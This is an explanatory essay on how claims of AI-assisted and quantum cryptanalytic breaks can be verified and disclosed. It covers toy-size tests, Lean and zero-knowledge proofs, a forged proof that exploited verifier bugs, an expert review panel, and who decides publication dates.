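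Anthropic and OpenAI might have used such a test in December. If the reports of an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves are right, and the attack is too slow to run at full size, a reviewer could have sent public keys on curves of 128, 144 and 160 bits. The best published method needs about 2^80 operations for a 160-bit curve, so finding that private key within an hour would have shown a large advance. Comparing the times for the three sizes would have shown how fast the work grows with key size, and companies could then have roughly estimated the danger at 256 bits. But the growth rate would also have given rivals a clue to the kind of method, and the test would have failed if the flaw were specific to one 256-bit curve.

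### A claim that failed at toy sizes

Small demonstrations also catch mistakes. On 25 June 2026, four researchers posted an argument that an ordinary computer could recover HAWK keys in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the key size. The argument relied on four unproved assumptions that the researchers had not tested, and they said they were not claiming that HAWK was broken.

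Saarinen spent two days and perhaps a few hundred prompts implementing the attack with the help of AI models. In dimension 8, it succeeded in 17 of 2,467 tries. In dimension 16, it failed all 51 times. Those failures alone show little, because even the dimension-8 success rate would have produced only 0.35 successes on average in 51 tries. Stronger evidence came from an algebraic quantity related to how many tries the attack needs. Its average rose from 242 in dimension 8 to 87,330 in dimension 16, a factor of 361. If the work grew with the cube of the dimension, as the researchers had argued, doubling the dimension would have multiplied the work by eight.

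One of the four assumptions was wrong. Cong Ling, one of the researchers, acknowledged this on NIST's mailing list in July and credited colleagues who had used AI. Those colleagues could find the error within days because the whole argument was public. If the researchers had announced a break and withheld the reasoning, HAWK's designers would have had nothing to examine.

Anthropic's attack appeared on the same mailing list on 28 July, in the thread "HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1". A cryptographer replied within about five hours that the result checked out, according to the security vendor Qtonic Quantum (2026). Others in the thread argued that AI-assisted attacks should come with machine-checked proofs or working demonstrations on scaled-down targets. One participant wanted agreed rules for judging such claims, arguing that AI will produce more of them than people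 can settle and that nobody has the resources to run their own verifier on every one.

This proposal would shift most of the work of checking to the person who makes the claim. Some conferences already ask authors for working code, and Saarinen predicts that they will also require a machine-checkable proof when the proof is a key part of the paper. The slides mention conference papers with 50 pages of proofs that reviewers didn't have to read.

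### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Lean, the best-known proof checker, is a programming language in which an author writes out every logical step, and a small core program checks each one. The reader doesn't have to trust the author's reasoning or the AI model that produced it. But Cryptography Engineering warns that the value of such a proof depends heavily on how the author worded the theorem, and that checking the wording often takes a human expert.

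The statement "there is a fast program that finds the private key for this public key" is true of every public key, because one possible program just prints that private key. A useful theorem has to describe a particular program that works for randomly chosen keys, and count its operations realistically.

A correct theorem may also leave open whether the attack is practical. Anthropic put its lattice results in a public repository of formal mathematics, but the CIRG panel had to estimate separately how many operations the attack would need at ML-KEM's size.

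An ordinary formal proof also doesn't help someone who wants to keep a method secret, because the method is written out in it.

### Proving possession of a secret program

A zero-knowledge proof can keep the method out of the published evidence. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a toy example, a program that adds two private numbers and outputs the total. If the total is 5, a reader can use the proof to verify that the program ran correctly but can't tell whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

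In March 2026, Google's quantum-computing group and its co-authors used this technique for a real attack. They had found a cheaper way to run Shor's algorithm against secp256k1, the elliptic curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use for signatures. The secret was a quantum circuit, which is a list of operations for a quantum computer. It performs point addition, the step that takes up most of the attack. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, describe the procedure, which has five steps:

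1. The authors write the circuit as a file and publish the file's fingerprint, so that they can't swap in another circuit later.
2. They publish a checking program. It takes the circuit as a hidden input, simulates it on an ordinary computer, compares its answers with the correct ones, and counts the qubits and operations.
3. The checking program derives its test inputs from the contents of the circuit file. The authors can't pick easy tests, because any change to the circuit changes all the tests.
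4. The authors run the checking program inside software that records the state of a simulated processor at every step. Each state has to follow from the one before, and the software turns this requirement into equations.
5. The software produces a short proof that all the equations hold, without revealing the hidden circuit. Anyone can check the proof.

The difficulty of running a quantum attack depends mainly on how many qubits and Toffoli gates it uses. Toffoli gates are three-qubit operations that take substantial resources to carry out reliably. The researchers proved that they had one circuit with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and another with at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million. Both gave the right answer on all 9,024 test inputs. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass this test with probability at most 0.99^9024, or about 2^−130. Rarer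 errors hardly matter, because Shor's algorithm tolerates them.

The proof covers point addition only. For the whole attack, Babbush and colleagues count 28 point additions, each with three table lookups of 2^16 gates:

28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2^16) = 81.1 million

The paper reports this as at most 90 million gates, a calculation anyone can repeat with the standard formula. The proof doesn't cover the paper's best-known figures, fewer than half a million physical qubits and about nine minutes to break a key, which are estimates for a machine that nobody has built.

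The proof also reveals a little about the design, including that the attack groups point additions together. Babbush and colleagues thought this harmless because all recent work groups them the same way. They withheld the rest because a detailed blueprint could help an attacker and elliptic curves are hard to replace. They also worried that an estimate without evidence would look unscientific and could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies.

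In principle, somebody could use the same procedure for an attack that runs on ordinary computers. The attack program would be the hidden input, and the checking program would generate random keys and confirm that the attack recovers them. But the whole attack would have to run inside the recording software, which is much slower than running it directly. Google's run took billions of processor steps, and an attack of 2^52 operations would take roughly a million times as many. If an attack is small enough to run this way, the finder can more easily demonstrate it by breaking a key that an outsider supplies. Zero-knowledge proofs are most useful when no demonstration is possible, as when the attack needs a quantum computer that doesn't exist yet.

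### A forged proof and an open contest

Two weeks after Google published, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits produced a proof that appeared to beat both circuits. It reported 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's verifier accepted it.

Ryan had found two bugs in the checking program. The program assumed that every operation in the hidden file was one of 18 permitted types, so an invalid code could make it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. It also let an operation use the same qubit as both input and output, which let a circuit erase data in a way that a real quantum circuit can't. The true count was nearly six million gates. A count of zero would have made any expert suspicious, but Ryan could have forged a believable number just as easily.

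Google fixed the bugs, and its own results still held, but for those two weeks a valid proof was weaker evidence than it seemed. Trail of Bits concludes that with such proofs, readers trust programming languages, compilers and proof systems instead of scientific experts. Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published the checking program, so anyone who withholds an attack should publish everything else.

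The circuits themselves stayed secret for about two months. Schrottenloher (2026) published a full design with similar resource requirements, along with code, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later open contest that went further, in which more than 100 participants and their AI agents improved a public circuit step by step and an automatic checker scored each entry.

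| Circuit | What is public | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest qubits | Proof only | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest gates | Proof only | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | Full design | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | Full design | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Long and colleagues, adapted for Shor's algorithm | Full design | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

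The contest's score multiplies the two resource counts, and Long and colleagues report that their best entry by late July scored more than 50% below Google's low-gate circuit. That overstates the gain because the contest set an easier task, in which one of the two points is ordinary data. Their adapted circuit performs the task that Shor's algorithm needs, and it scores about 34% below Google's after an allowance for its occasional failures. That comparison is still rough because the teams count resources differently.

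Craig Gidney, one of Google's authors, had not expected the secret to last the year. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that an earlier paper from the group had already described a more compact way to multiply, which is the part of point addition that uses the most resources. Schrottenloher worked out the rest by reading the group's papers together, as anyone could have done.

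Gidney now thinks that announcing a solution while hiding it was a mistake and that "We should just publish openly." Such an announcement draws attention to a small field, and the contest was a direct result of the paper. Merely knowing that a solution exists can also help someone find it. And if working quantum computers existed, a violent adversary would learn from the announcement whom to threaten.

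These are good objections to announcing a secret, whatever evidence comes with it. They don't show that the proof failed as evidence, and Schrottenloher's open circuits support Google's figures. But the proof's precision, which made it useful to defenders, also gave competitors an exact target. A laboratory could publish a looser limit, such as "under 2,000 qubits". Bitcoin's developers would still know to hurry, but competitors would have a less exact target.

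### Two weeks with a panel

A hospital or a bank can't tell from these checks how worried it should be. For that, it needs experts who have seen the method. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic sent its lattice papers to several of the cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), and on 30 November CIRG published its assessment under the group's name.

Two weeks is quick, about half the time Anthropic's researchers had spent checking the attack on seven-round AES. But the panel only had to show that the lattice attack was far from feasible, which takes less precision than calculating an exact figure.

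Anthropic said it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on schemes without the repeating patterns. The panel reported this too, though it had no direct way to confirm it. Other results in the papers strengthened the theory behind the pattern-free schemes, and CIRG counted all this as meaningful evidence that they are secure.

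A failed search for a break is reassuring if the strongest model spent several months on it, but is almost no evidence of security if a weak model spent an afternoon. CIRG therefore asked the laboratories to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. The request is sensible, but a laboratory can't prove that a search failed by producing a key, as it could prove a break. A panel could test how good the search is by including a scheme with a flaw that only the panel knows about. If the model misses that flaw, its failure to break ML-KEM is less reassuring.

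Anthropic published the papers on the day of the assessment, so anyone could check the panel's work. A panel that reviewed a secret attack would be harder to hold to account. Outsiders would need to know who chose the members, who pays them and whether they saw the whole method. Each added member could also leak the method. The flaws announced in December could have tested this arrangement, but the public got assurances from the companies and government agencies, and no independent panel published an assessment.

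### Mage

*MAGE* (Erickson, 2025) gives readers no way to check its results. Lily Erickson trained a transformer with 784 million trainable parameters to predict private keys from public keys on secp256r1, also called P-256. The paper calls the results "nothing short of disturbing" and gives that as a reason to withhold the model's design, trained weights and training code. Erickson released only the results, as a spreadsheet file.

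The results don't show a break. The model memorised 100,000 training keys with 99% accuracy. On keys it had not seen, it guessed 0.42% of the bytes correctly, compared with 0.39% for blind guessing. When Erickson trained it on a constant supply of new keys, 35 million in all, the model did not improve.

The paper argues that memorising keys could itself become an attack. It estimates that a model that had memorised 10^18 keys would have a 0.00024% chance of catching at least one login in a year at a group of large companies. But P-256 has about 10^77 possible keys, so even with tens of billions of logins, each using a new key, the chance is below one in 10^48.

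Readers can correct that arithmetic because it is published, but they can't do the same for the 0.42% score. If Erickson scored the model on all 38,200 test keys, at 32 bytes each, blind guessing should get about 4,775 bytes right, give or take 70. A score of 0.42% would mean more than 5,000 correct bytes, which is too many to be luck. Erickson may have scored only some of the keys, or some test data may have been in the training set. A real pattern in P-256 is much less likely, given the later failure on new keys. Someone with the code could probably find the cause in an afternoon.

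Erickson could also have kept the code private and invited strangers to send new public keys to test the model. The model would have failed, and the paper would have reported a useful negative result. Withholding the code without this test made the failed experiment look dangerous.

### Who should decide

Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* invited researchers and policymakers to agree on rules for disclosure, which suggests that nobody has settled who should make these decisions.

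The people who find an attack know it best, but a company may gain from making its model look powerful or its product look safe, so they should be accountable for whether the claim is true. They can show that the claim is true by breaking a key that an outsider supplies, or with a zero-knowledge proof if nobody can run the attack yet.

A panel can better judge how serious the attack is. It should publish its members' names and conflicts of interest, along with a rough estimate of the resources the attack requires, and say so publicly if that estimate turns out to be wrong. It cannot force anyone to publish or migrate.

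Governments can order their own agencies to replace a scheme and press suppliers to do the same. They answer to courts and legislatures, at least in democracies, but their intelligence agencies may want to use the attack. Saarinen compares today's closed American models to the US government's attempts to control cryptography in the 1990s, and wants open science to resist both corporate and government control.

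It therefore seems unwise to let the finders, the panel or the government decide alone when to publish the method. The finders could set a publication date when they announce the attack, and the panel could advise whether it allows enough time for repairs. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to ask for a fixed period and give the panel its reasons, and the panel could disagree publicly. The date matters most for the panel and the government, because outsiders can't check a cost estimate or a reason for secrecy until they see the method.
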